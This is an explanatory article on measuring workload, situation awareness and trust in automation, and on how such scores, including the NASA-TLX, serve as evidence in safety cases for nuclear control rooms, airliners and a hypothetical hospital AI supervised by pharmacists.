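# Workload, Situation Awareness and Trust Measures as Evidence in Safety Cases

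## What workload, situation awareness and trust are, and how they are measured

Workload, situation awareness and trust in automation are concepts from human factors, the study of how people work with machines and how to design machines to suit them. Researchers measure all three concepts with questionnaires, quizzes, records of behaviour and sensors on the body. Companies and engineers cite these measurements when they argue that a system is safe because a person is supervising it.

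In an invented example, a company sells an AI system that adjusts drug orders in a hospital, and a pharmacist has to approve each change before it takes effect. When the regulator asks why the system is safe, the company answers that the pharmacist will stop any dangerous change. As proof, it offers a trial in which twenty pharmacists used the system for a shift and then filled in questionnaires. On average, they rated their workload at 38 out of 100 and their trust in the system at 5.8 out of 7, and said they had understood what was going on, but nobody counted how many dangerous changes they let through.

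The company's submission is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A claim is a statement in that argument that could be false. Here, the claim is that pharmacists will stop dangerous changes. Evidence is what the company observed and offers to support the claim, in this case the questionnaire scores.

Claims of this type have had a poor reputation since 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) restates them. An organisation brings in automatic control because it does the job more reliably or more cheaply than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. Checking takes skill, since an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for and could not take over effectively if needed.

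### The three constructs

Psychologists use the word "construct" for a quantity they cannot observe directly but infer from what people say, what they do or how their bodies respond.

Workload is the demand a task places on a person relative to what that person can give, and in this field it mostly means mental demand. People miss things when workload is too high, and get bored and let their attention drift when it is too low. The usual reason for measuring workload as well as performance is that people can keep their performance steady for a while by trying harder, so the strain shows before the errors do. *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* (de Winter, 2014) adapts a grid from the psychologist Peter Hancock that shows how changes in workload and performance can diverge. Rising workload with stable performance suggests that an operator is investing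 effort or changing strategy, while falling workload with worsening performance suggests that the operator has given up. The pharmacists' score of 38 out of 100 could therefore mean that they found the checking easy or that they had more or less stopped doing it.

Situation awareness (SA) means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. These three levels come from a 1995 model by the engineer Mica Endsley. A pharmacist with good SA sees that the system has raised a dose, realises that this patient's kidneys are failing, and foresees that the drug will build up in the blood by evening. The safety argument for SA is that a person who has lost track of what the automation is doing will step in late or wrongly, if at all.

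Trust is a person's attitude that a system will do what they rely on it to do. Reliance is whether the person then accepts, checks or overrides the system's output. People can rely on a system they distrust, as when a pharmacist approves its changes because the queue is long. More trust is not always better, so a trust score of 5.8 out of 7 is good only if the system is trustworthy enough to justify it. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overtrust, which is delegating to a system where it is weak, from undertrust, which is withholding reliance where it is strong.

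Workload and situation awareness (SA) overlap. *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* treats the effort of staying aware as part of the crew's mental workload, because it uses up attention. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, and SA fell by about 20% as workload increased. Low workload does not guarantee high SA, because someone who has stopped keeping track has less to do and may feel relaxed for that reason.

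### Four kinds of measure

The study by Vogl and colleagues is a useful example because it used every common kind of measure. Twenty-four US Army aviators worked through four ten-minute blocks of a desktop simulation. They had to put out warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a drifting circle on a target and balance fuel between tanks, all at the same time. An automated assistant could take over some of these tasks. The researchers varied the display and the way the assistant took over. The "transparent" display had an extra panel that explained when and why the assistant would act, and the "opaque" display did not. The assistant either suggested a handover and waited, or simply took the task.

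Self-report means asking people what they experience. After each block, the aviators completed the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), the most widely used workload questionnaire, which in this study averaged six ratings into one score. Self-report is inexpensive and captures experiences that instruments cannot measure, but it depends on people knowing their own state and being willing to report it.

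A knowledge probe is a question with a checkable answer. The team used the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which freezes the simulation and asks the participant questions, such as which tasks the assistant had been handling during the previous round. A wrong answer lowers the score even if the participant is confident in it. However, freezing the simulation adds an interruption that does not occur in real work.

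Behavioural measures record what people do without asking them about it, but the behaviour still needs interpreting, and the interpretation can change with the role. An eye tracker recorded how long each aviator looked at a task that the assistant was supposed to be handling, and the researchers counted longer looks as a sign of lower trust. That interpretation is reasonable for an aviator with three other tasks waiting. It would be wrong for the hospital pharmacist, whose whole job is to look closely at the machine's work.

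Pupil size is a physiological signal that increases with mental effort, so the team compared pupil size during each block with pupil size at rest. Pupils also widen in dim light, so the aviators rested in front of both versions of the screen before the test began. A chest strap recorded heart activity.

### Reliability, sensitivity and validity

A measure is reliable if it gives about the same score when nothing relevant has changed. If a pharmacist rates two equally busy shifts at 35 and 70, a single rating from her is weak evidence of her workload.

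A measure should also be sensitive, meaning that its score changes when the thing it measures changes. The aviators' results leave it unclear whether NASA-TLX was sensitive to workload. Average scores in the four conditions ranged from 59.9 to 62.2 on a 100-point scale, while individual aviators typically differed from the average by nine or ten points. Yet when Vogl and colleagues analysed ten workload indicators together, they found a clear difference between the two displays and concluded that the transparent one raised workload. The questionnaire may have missed a real change, or the other indicators, several of which were scores on the tasks themselves, may have picked up something besides workload.

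Construct validity is whether an instrument measures the construct it is named after. Workload and awareness can't be observed directly, so researchers usually test validity by checking whether different measures of the same construct agree, and often they don't. In the aviator study, pupils widened by 8 to 10% over rest with the opaque display and by only 5 to 6% with the transparent one. On its own, this would suggest that the opaque display took more effort, the reverse of the overall conclusion. The SA measures also disagreed. With the opaque display and voluntary handovers, the aviators got their highest score on SAGAT's comprehension questions (0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1) but gave their own understanding its lowest average rating (4.22 out of 7). The order of the ratings means little, because they ranged only from 4.22 to 4.46 across conditions. But the comprehension scores ranged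 from 0.57 to 0.85, so the two measures probably did not measure the same thing.

Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, also describe earlier work in which workload ratings and readings from five physiological sensors were largely independent. They note other studies in which the measures did converge, and think the evidence for convergence may be stronger when researchers follow the same person over time instead of comparing people. The claim "workload was low" in a safety case is therefore incomplete unless the writer states which measure was low.

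Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a separate outcome, such as task performance. The drug company could test it by planting known wrong doses (seeded errors) among the system's proposals and checking whether pharmacists with better scores caught more of them. An instrument can have construct validity but lack predictive validity. For example, it may accurately measure how busy a pharmacist felt without predicting which doses she missed.

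### What a correlation means

Researchers usually express predictive validity as a correlation coefficient, r. For each person, take the distance of the score x from the average score and multiply it by the distance of the outcome y from the average outcome. Add up the products, then divide by a term that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

An r of 1 means that all the points lie on a rising straight line, an r of −1 means that they all lie on a falling one, and an r of 0 means that the two variables have no linear relationship.

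Squaring r gives the share of variance explained. Suppose someone has to guess how many seeded errors each pharmacist caught. Without the scores, the best guess for everyone is the group average, and the variance is the average squared difference between the guess and the actual count. With the scores, each guess can come from the best-fitting straight line, and r² is the fraction by which that average squared difference shrinks.

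Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, cite an average r of .46 between objective SA measures and performance, from a meta-analysis by Endsley. Squaring that gives about .21, so SA scores account for roughly a fifth of the variance in performance. Using them to predict performance reduces the typical prediction error by only about 11%. A correlation of .46 is respectable by the standards of psychology and can help to compare two designs across a group of users, but it is weak evidence that a particular reviewer will catch a particular error.

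Workload ratings tend to correlate more weakly with performance. Matthews and colleagues list correlations between overall NASA-TLX scores and ten measures of performance. The strongest was −.35, for accuracy at arithmetic among 112 people on a timed memory task, which explains 12% of the variance. Among 342 people watching for signals in a twelve-minute vigilance task, the correlation was −.01. Another correlation, −.21 among 121 people, was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce one so large, but it explains only about 4% of the variance.

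A correlation coefficient (r) measures only straight-line relationships, so if both overload and boredom cause errors, the correlation between workload and errors could be close to zero even though workload matters a great deal. It also does not show that the construct being scored caused the outcome, a point human factors researchers have been arguing about for two decades.

### Causes, labels or tools for prediction

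Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that the field was relying on everyday notions presented as science. Their main example was complacency, the idea that operators of reliable automation stop paying attention. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into specific things that can be measured. They also argued that no observation could prove these models wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for. They proposed studying characteristics of performance instead and putting less weight on uncertain states of mind.

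Explanations based on situation awareness can easily become circular. *The danger of losing situation awareness* (Dekker, 2015) gives an example from the researcher John Flach: the crew lost situation awareness because they were complacent, and we know they were complacent because they lost situation awareness.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008), in *Situation awareness, mental workload, and trust in automation*, answered that all three constructs rest on a large body of experiments. Researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and self-report, distinguish them from performance, and use them to understand and predict how people and systems will perform together.

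De Winter tried to settle the matter with a distinction from the statistician David Hand. In representational measurement, the numbers mirror relations that exist in the world, as weights do for rocks. In operational measurement, the procedure itself defines the quantity, and the measure is judged by whether it predicts anything useful. A quality-of-life scale may help to predict suicide risk even if no single thing called quality of life exists. On this view, workload and SA sit near the operational end. Their defenders then don't have to show that either is a single real thing, but if the scores predict poorly, there is no other justification for using them. De Winter also suspected that the NASA-TLX was dominant more because it was already popular than because it had any proven advantage over its rivals.

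Dekker called this solution an "ethical cop-out". Whatever researchers intend, investigators and courts treat lost awareness as a real event for which a person is to blame. He cites a coroner who found that the crew of an American jet had lost "situational awareness" when they bombed the wrong village in Afghanistan in 2007 and killed three British soldiers. He argues that anyone can, with hindsight, find something an operator did not know. A reply to Dekker, *Broken components versus broken systems*, keeps the concept but argues that systems lose situation awareness, not people. If that is right, testing the pharmacist alone leaves out the alerts, the patient record and the ward staff.

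The debate has since resumed, with more attention to numbers. De Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, accept asking how demanding a task was or checking whether an operator understands it, but object to treating the answers as measurements of a coherent psychological entity. They also say that SA scores correlate only moderately with performance after correcting for researchers' tendency to report their better results. Endsley and Sasangohar reply that Parasuraman and his co-authors refuted the 2004 critique long ago, and that the newer, lower estimates don't account for which aspects of SA should matter for which aspects of performance. The drug company doesn't need to settle this debate, because it has to show that its scores correlate with catching wrong doses whether they reflect a cause or only serve as a predictor. Its trial collected no data on that.

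## How a score becomes evidence for a safety claim

Suppose the drug company repeats its trial with planted wrong doses and finds that pharmacists who reported lower workload caught more of those doses. The result would help, but it would describe twenty people on one shift, while the safety case makes a claim about every pharmacist who will use the system. To support that claim, the company has to argue from the score to the workload it is meant to measure, from workload to performance in the test, from test performance to performance in operation, and from operation to risk. Each step needs an assumption, and a safety case that cites only the score leaves those assumptions unstated.

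### Measured claims and useful claims

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a method for making the steps from evidence to a claim explicit. Evidence first supports a claim about "something measured". This claim describes the evidence itself, for example that engineers ran certain software tests and got certain results. The writer of the safety case then replaces it with a claim about "something useful", for example that the software contains no unreachable code. The replacement needs a theory that connects the two claims, and the theory may need a safety case of its own.

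An example of a mismatch between a measure and a claim comes from the Second World War. To decide where to add armour to its planes, the US Army Air Force counted the bullet holes in those that returned from combat. Fuselages had 1.73 holes per square foot and engines had 1.11, so the fuselage seemed to need armour more. The statistician Abraham Wald concluded that planes with heavy engine damage were missing from the sample because they had not come back, and that the armour should go where the returning planes had fewer holes. The count accurately measured damage, but the Air Force needed to know how damage affected survival.

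Workload ratings can mislead in a similar way. *Situation Awareness, Workload and Performance*, by Harris, Mansikka and Virtanen, describes simulated air combat in which pilots with a poor grasp of the tactical situation reported low workload and performed poorly. They did not know that they should have been working harder. It was true that the pilots reported low workload, but it would have been wrong to infer that they were coping.

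Bloomfield and Rushby require the supporting claims in each step to entail the conclusion, with the help of a "side-claim" that states the conditions under which the step holds. If the claims only "strongly suggest" the conclusion, the reasoning is faulty or a claim is missing. The writer also has to look for defeaters, which are doubts that could invalidate a step, until no credible one remains that could change the decision. Psychological theories rarely meet this standard, because they describe what people tend to do. A safety case that relies on such a theory therefore has to state the missing part as an assumption.

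### One claim, step by step

In a hypothetical control room, an automatic system should start a backup pump when the water level in a tank falls. If the pump fails to start, the operators have ten minutes to notice. The applicant (the company seeking approval) wants to claim that they will notice in time. Its evidence is how operators in a simulator scored on a quiz about the state of the plant. In the table, each claim depends on the one below it.

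| Claim | Assumption behind the step | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Risk: undetected pump failures add acceptably little to the chance of an accident | The risk model has the right failure rates, and operators who notice can still act | The fault that stops the pump also sets off a dozen other alarms |
| Operation: operators will detect a failed start within ten minutes | The simulator, crews and scenarios represent the plant | Crews in the test were expecting a failure |
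| Test: operators detected failed starts within ten minutes in the simulator | People who know the state of the plant notice this failure | Crews with high scores missed the pump |
| Construct: operators knew the state of the plant | The questions cover what matters, and correct answers reflect knowledge | No question concerned the pump, or a question prompted operators to look at it |
| Score: operators answered 85% of the questions correctly | The applicant recorded and marked the answers accurately | The answer key was wrong |

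The applicant could check the claim about the test directly by making the pump fail in the simulator and timing the crews. With those times, the applicant would no longer need the quiz to show that crews had noticed the failure. The quiz could still help explain why some crews were slow, or show that a crew had noticed by luck.

Even a questionnaire in regular use can fail to measure the construct it is meant to measure. In *Revisiting the Brief Nuclear Usability Measure*, Kovesdi (2024) analysed the answers of ten licensed operators from three US nuclear plants, using statistics that included Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people's answers to questions about the same construct rise and fall together. Alpha was 0.79 for the workload questions but only 0.48 for questions in which operators rated their own awareness. Ten people are too few for precise figures, but Kovesdi plausibly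 suggests that people may find it hard to report on conditions they are not aware of, and that their ratings may reflect confidence instead. A high alpha would not prove validity either, since answers can also rise and fall together because the questions all measure something else, such as frustration.

The next two steps usually rest on correlations, and correlations weaken along a chain. Suppose awareness scores correlate at .46 with detection in the simulator, and detection in the simulator correlates at .70 with detection in the plant (an invented figure). If the scores are related to detection in the plant only through performance in the simulator, their correlation with it is the product, .46 × .70 = .32, which explains about 10% of the variance. Without that condition, the two correlations settle very little. If r₁₂ links scores to simulator performance and r₂₃ links simulator performance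 to plant performance, the correlation between scores and plant performance can lie anywhere in the range

r₁₃ = r₁₂r₂₃ ± √[(1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₂₃²)]

which here runs from −.31 to .96. An applicant therefore cannot establish the whole chain by citing two studies that each cover half of it.

The nuclear industry has given the most attention to the step from simulator to plant. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues worked out the reasoning for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Integrated System Validation* (1997). They start from the position that nobody can prove a design will always perform acceptably, and that a design can only withstand serious attempts to show that it will not. Engineers can compare simulator results with the real plant for some normal operations, but not for accidents, so predictions about accidents have to rest on argument.

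According to O'Hara and colleagues, this argument depends on four kinds of validity. System representation validity requires the simulator, crews and events to resemble the real ones. Performance representation validity requires the measures to cover the aspects of performance that matter for safety. Test design validity fails if the procedure distorts the results, as it would if the most experienced crews always got the easy scenarios. Statistical conclusion validity requires the data to support the conclusion drawn about the acceptance criteria. A weakness in any of the four can lead to what they call a Type 1 error, in which reviewers validate a design whose real performance is unacceptable.

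The last step, estimating risk, requires the probability that operators will miss a failure. Suppose the pump is needed ten times a year and fails to start once in every 1,000 times. An undetected failure then occurs about once in 2,000 years if operators miss one failure in 20, and about once in 400 years if they miss one in four. A risk analyst cannot tell from an average workload of 38 out of 100 which miss rate to use. The calculation also assumes that operators are equally likely to miss the failure whatever caused it. That would be false if the pump tends to fail during power cuts, when operators have many other things to deal with.

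### How much a score should change an assessor's mind

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), an earlier account of Bloomfield and Rushby's method, adds that evidence must discriminate between a claim and its negation as well as support the claim. One way to express this is a formula that the statistician I. J. Good took from wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing:

weight of evidence = log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)]

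P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E | ¬C) is the probability if the claim is false. When the two are equal, the evidence has zero weight, however favourable it looks.

Suppose that 80% of designs whose operators detect failures in time get a workload rating of 40 or less, compared with 60% of other designs. A rating in that range is then 1.33 times as likely if a design's operators detect failures in time, so it should raise an assessor's confidence in that claim from 50% to 57%. Now suppose that crews detected 20 out of 20 planted pump failures. That would happen 36% of the time if their true detection rate were 95%, and about 1% of the time if it were 80%. If those are the only two possibilities and the trials are independent, the result is 31 times as likely at the 95% rate, so it should raise the assessor's confidence in that rate from 50%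 to 97%.

These numbers are invented. To calculate the weight of a workload rating, an applicant would need real ratings from designs whose operators miss failures, and a trial of one new design cannot supply them. Bloomfield and Rushby accept rough judgements in place of exact probabilities, and even a rough judgement of how likely the same rating would be if the claim were false is a useful check. For the pharmacists, the same rating would be quite likely, because people who approve changes without checking them also have an easy shift.

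*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied the method to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One claim was that incident monitoring detects all novel attacks within one day. The paper found that doubt could remain about whether detection would be that fast. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, assessors can set a residual doubt aside and weigh the remaining evidence, in this case evidence that monitoring can detect attacks at all. But if the doubt is significant and nobody can remove or mitigate it, the case fails. The claim that operators will detect the pump failure within ten minutes has the same weak point. Awareness scores may support the claim that operators will detect the failure, but only timed detections can support the ten-minute limit.

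### Pass/fail and diagnostic measures in nuclear control rooms

The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711) guides NRC staff on what to look for when a company seeks approval for a nuclear plant or a change to one. The 2012 third revision calls for the applicant to test the complete control room with representative crews and a hierarchy of measures. Plant performance is at the top, followed by the operators' primary tasks, such as detecting and responding to a fault, and their secondary tasks, such as finding the right screen. Situation awareness is next, then workload, and finally physical matters such as whether operators can see the displays and reach the controls.

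O'Hara and colleagues illustrated such a hierarchy with an accident in which a reactor loses its feedwater supply. Plant-level measures include the reactor's temperature and water level. Task-level measures include how long the crew takes to verify that the emergency cooling pumps have started automatically, which is close to a direct test of the claim about the backup pump.

The applicant has to declare each measure either pass/fail or diagnostic. A pass/fail measure determines whether the test has validated the design. A diagnostic measure helps the applicant understand what the crews did and analyse their errors. The applicant also has to give a criterion for each measure and explain its basis, which can be an engineering requirement, a benchmark system, a norm from earlier systems or expert judgement.

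The NRC lists five characteristics that the applicant should describe for its measures. All five can be difficult to achieve for workload and awareness.

| Characteristic | What the NRC means by it | Difficulty for workload and awareness scores |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | The measure accurately represents the aspect of performance it is for | Measures of the same construct often disagree |
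| Reliability | The same behaviour in identical circumstances gives the same result | A crew cannot meet the same surprise twice |
| Sensitivity | The scale and the frequency of measurement suit what the applicant is assessing | One rating after a scenario can hide a short peak |
| Unobtrusiveness | Measuring changes the person's mental or physical processes as little as possible | Questions can direct operators to information they would not have looked for |
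| Objectivity | The measure rests on easily observed phenomena | Ratings rest on private experience |

Predictive validity is not one of the five characteristics, nor was it among the eleven that O'Hara and colleagues discussed in 1997. The omission matters a great deal for an awareness score, because the applicant can address all five characteristics without showing that crews with higher scores miss fewer failures. It hardly matters for a measure such as time to detect a failure, which is itself the performance of interest.

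The NRC's position on workload and awareness can also be read in two ways. One objective of the tests is to show that operators can do their tasks in time "with effective situational awareness, and acceptable workload levels". That sounds like a condition of acceptance, but the applicant may be able to declare both measures diagnostic. At a 2015 workshop, O'Hara's list of issues that needed more work included how to identify pass/fail measures and how to set criteria for cognitive ones. Gyrd Skraaning of the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway, argued there that checking scores against criteria is only a first step. In his view, the final judgement resembles a court case or a safety case, because assessors have to weigh many results together without a formula. The workshop papers appear in *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications*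 (2017), from the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body.

### Workload in the certification of airliners

The US Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires an airliner's minimum flight crew to be "sufficient for safe operation", based on factors that include the workload on individual crew members. *Appendix D to Part 25*, which was still in the code in June 2026, contains the criteria. It covers six functions, including navigation, collision avoidance and command decisions, and ten workload factors, such as how long pilots have to concentrate, how much monitoring the aircraft's systems need, and what happens if one pilot becomes incapacitated.

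The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not set a maximum score for these criteria. The FAA's *Minimum Flightcrew* (1993) describes a way to comply in which pilots fly realistic scenarios and compare the new cockpit with a reference cockpit. The FAA asks for coarse rankings because it considers pilots, aircraft and test conditions too variable for precise measurement. Manufacturers can also calculate what share of the available time the pilots' tasks take up, but the FAA says there is no absolute standard for interpreting the result. Higher workload does not necessarily make an aircraft unacceptable, but the certification team has to agree that suitably trained pilots can accomplish everything in Appendix D.

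Workload is therefore part of the legal test, but experts decide whether a design passes, largely by asking whether pilots can do the work. Comparison with a reference cockpit also strengthens the inference from test results to operation. If airlines have flown the older design safely for years and pilots find the new one no harder, the older design's record is some evidence about the new one. This evidence is weaker the more the designs differ, and the FAA warns that comparison may be less valuable when a new design significantly changes the level of automation or the pilots' duties. The same difficulty matters for the European trials of airliners with one pilot at the controls. The FAA also tells manufacturers to consider predictive validity, which the NRC's five characteristics omit, when they choose a method of analysis.

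### Acceptance condition or explanation

The argument for making workload and awareness conditions of acceptance is that extra effort can hide a bad design for a while. O'Hara and colleagues argue that regulators should not accept adequate performance under very high workload, because the strain may last much longer in a real plant than in a test. They compare such a crew to a safety system already running at full capacity. Harris and colleagues add that when two pilots fly equally well, the one with less spare mental capacity will do worse once the task gets harder.

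Measuring awareness can also reveal a danger before it affects the plant. O'Hara and colleagues cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took a high reading in one tank as a sign of too much water while the reactor was losing water through a stuck valve. The loss of critical safety functions followed this misunderstanding. In a short test, a crew with the same misunderstanding might do the right thing by chance. Harris and colleagues say that measuring awareness helps distinguish competent pilots from lucky ones.

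People who would use the scores only as explanations can accept all of this and still object to a pass mark. Neither higher nor lower workload is always better. Harris and colleagues note that a pilot may work hard to build up awareness when the situation does not obviously demand it, and so perform better in the long run. A limit on workload could count against that pilot and favour one who has lost track of the situation. It could also encourage designers to lower the ratings by giving operators less to check. And if crews detect every planted failure in demanding and realistic scenarios, a mediocre awareness score may only mean that the questions covered things they did not need to know.

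The objection applies most strongly to using a good score in place of performance data. If a design must pass on both detection times and workload, an inaccurate workload measure will mostly cause reviewers to reject some safe designs. But they could approve a dangerous design if a good workload rating can make up for missing detection times. The pharmacists' rating of 38 is not as strong a reason to approve the drug system as a very high rating would be to delay it. Such a rating would matter even if they had caught every planted error, since a busier shift might be too much for them.

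## The NASA Task Load Index: scoring, meaning and link with performance

Suppose the pharmacists' 38 out of 100 is a NASA-TLX score, which the company calculated from each pharmacist's ratings of six aspects of the shift. To interpret the score, an assessor has to know what the six scales measure and how the company combined the ratings.

### Where the six scales came from

*Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (Hart and Staveland, 1988) defined workload as the cost a person incurs to reach a particular level of performance. Two people can therefore do the same job equally well and have different workloads. Hart and Staveland acknowledged that this leaves no objective standard for checking whether a rating is right.

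They also expected people to mean different things by "workload". They asked people in a wide range of occupations about 19 possible components. For each of at least 14 components, more than 60% of respondents considered it equivalent to workload. They then analysed ratings from 16 experiments, which ranged from memory tests to simulated flights. After each task, participants rated their overall workload and nine components of it. Before the experiments, the 247 participants most often picked time pressure as the component that mattered. But their ratings of overall workload correlated most strongly with their ratings of task difficulty (r = .83), and adding time pressure to the other components did little to improve predictions of overall workload. One likely reason is that many of the experiments did not deliberately vary time pressure.

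Hart and Staveland limited the final questionnaire to six scales so that operators could complete it during or just after real work. They dropped stress, fatigue and type of activity, and split task difficulty into mental and physical demand. They also merged mental and physical effort, a decision they described as arbitrary.

| Scale | What the person rates | Low and high ends |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task required | Low to high |
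| Physical demand | How much pushing, pulling, turning and other activity it required | Low to high |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure the pace of the task created | Low to high |
| Performance | How successful the person thinks they were | Good to poor |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work to perform at that level | Low to high |
| Frustration | How discouraged, irritated and stressed the person felt, as opposed to content and relaxed | Low to high |

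On the performance scale, a low number means good performance, and people who overlook this give the opposite of the answer they intend. The scale also makes people's opinion of their own performance part of their workload score, which is a problem when researchers compare that score with actual performance.

To test the new version, Hart and Staveland had six men perform thirteen kinds of task. The six ratings together explained 86% of the variance in a separate rating of overall workload. This is good evidence that the scales cover what people mean when they rate their workload, but not that people judge their workload correctly, because the same men gave both ratings. In another study, people rated the same tasks again after four weeks, and the two sets of ratings correlated at .83, which suggests the scale is fairly reliable.

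### Weighted and raw scores

In the original method, the person also makes 15 comparisons, one for each possible pair of scales, and chooses the member of the pair that contributed more to the workload of the task. The weight of a scale is the number of times the person chose it. Weights run from 0 to 5 and always add up to 15. With ratings r and weights w, the two common scores are:

weighted score = Σ(w × r) / 15

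raw score = Σr / 6

One pharmacist's answers after a busy shift might look like this:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | 290 | 15 | 950 |

Her weighted score is 950 / 15 = 63.3 and her raw score is 290 / 6 = 48.3. The weighted score is higher because she gave the most weight to the scales she rated highest and none to physical demand, whose low rating reduces the raw score. If she had ranked the scales in the opposite order, the same ratings would have given a weighted score of 32.0. If the company's 38 is a raw score and the pharmacists rated physical demand near zero, their other five ratings averaged about 46.

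Hart and Staveland introduced weights to reduce the disagreement between people rating the same task. In the 16 experiments, the standard deviation was 48% of the mean for a single rating of overall workload and 39% for a weighted score. Those early weights came from people's general ideas about workload and did little to help the score detect changes in a task, so Hart and Staveland proposed asking about the specific task instead. Yet *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, Hart's 2006 review of 550 studies, describes weights that people give at the start of a study according to their personal definition of workload. A company that reports a weighted score should say whether its operators were asked about the specific task or about workload in general.

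Many researchers now skip the weights. Hart found 29 studies that compared raw and weighted scores. The raw score was sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes the same, and Hart concluded that "it seems you can take your pick". *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025), a critique from human–computer interaction, cites an analysis that attributes the weighted score's lower disagreement entirely to averaging several ratings. Hart and Staveland's own data only partly support this, since an unweighted average showed less disagreement than the single rating but more than the weighted score.

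Weighted and raw scores are not interchangeable, even if they are equally sensitive. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, defend the weights because they record what made a task demanding for each person. Seven people who completed the full version after a chart-reading task averaged 65.3 with weights and 51.8 without. Both averages used the same ratings, so the whole difference came from the weighting, though seven people are too few to establish the typical gap. An applicant who compares a raw score for a new design with a weighted score for an old one could report a large improvement that does not exist. According to *Design Matters* (2025), scale layout and the rounding of answers can also change the results.

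### Whether the ratings can be added up

Both scores are meaningful only if it makes sense to add the ratings. Ratings are ordinal if they show only which of two experiences was more demanding, and interval if equal steps on the scale also represent equal differences in demand. Hart and Staveland conceded that their ratings might not be interval data. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises, so a step in the middle of the scale represents a different change in workload from a step near the end.

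Suppose an operator rates display A at 80 for mental demand and 20 for time pressure, and display B at 55 for both. The averages are 50 and 55, so B seems more demanding. If the ratings are only ordinal, the 80 could equally be 95, because the order of the ratings would stay the same. Display A would then average 57.5 and seem more demanding than B, even though the operator's experience hadn't changed.

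Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, tested what kind of data people's ratings provide. They concluded that the ratings on each scale are interval data in most situations when researchers analyse a group, but ordinal for an individual. They found both methods of combining the scales meaningless, and recommended analysing the six scales separately. Combining the scales fails even for groups because interval scales have arbitrary units, just as temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Ten points of frustration need not equal ten points of time pressure, and there is no obvious way to convert one into the other.

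People who use the total score can defend it by arguing, as de Winter does, that an index may add up different things as long as it predicts something that matters.

Separate scales are useful in practice, whatever one thinks of the mathematics. A second, hypothetical pharmacist gives ratings of 20, 10, 20, 80, 60 and 100, in the order of the table. Her raw score is also 48.3, but she found the checking mentally easy, thinks she did it badly and is extremely frustrated. The first pharmacist worked hard under time pressure and thinks she did well. The first might need fewer orders per hour, while the second might have a screen that hides the information she needs. Hart regards being able to locate the source of a problem in this way as one of the questionnaire's continuing strengths.

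Testing the six scales separately raises the risk of false positives. If a company tests each scale at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%, assuming the tests are independent. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo therefore note that analysts have to correct for the number of tests. A company could also choose in advance the one or two scales that bear on its safety claim.

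Helton, Jackson and colleagues (2022) note in *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)* that earlier studies of how the answers group together cast doubt on whether the questionnaire measures a single thing. They replaced the frustration scale with one for emotional demand, and the performance scale with one for the demand of monitoring one's own performance. The new scales measure what the task required, rather than how the person felt and how well they did.

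### Workload or perceived difficulty

Matthews and colleagues cite the driving researcher Ray Fuller's argument that "workload" is just another word for difficulty. Hart and Staveland's correlation of .83 between the two ratings fits this view, but the ratings don't share the remaining 31% of their variance, so workload and difficulty may still differ. More recent researchers have not agreed on how they would differ. Babaei and colleagues cite a review that found 68 definitions of mental workload, some referring to the task, some to the person's effort and some to the result.

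A task can seem easier even when a person is doing more. Matthews and colleagues describe a driving-simulator experiment in which people rated their effort lower on wider lanes, even though they drove considerably faster, which presumably took more effort. Their ratings may have reflected how difficult the road seemed rather than how much effort they made.

A task can also seem easy to someone who does not know what it involves, as with the air combat pilots who did not realise they should have been working harder. To detect this among its pharmacists, the company would need another estimate of the demand, such as the time an expert takes to check each order properly.

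### Whether scores respond to the task

The main practical argument for the NASA-TLX is that its scores usually change when researchers make a task harder. In Hart and Staveland's validation study, male participants supervised a simulated process in which items arrived and moved at different speeds. Average workload rose from 47 in the easiest version to 73 in the hardest, while average performance fell from 700 points to 200.

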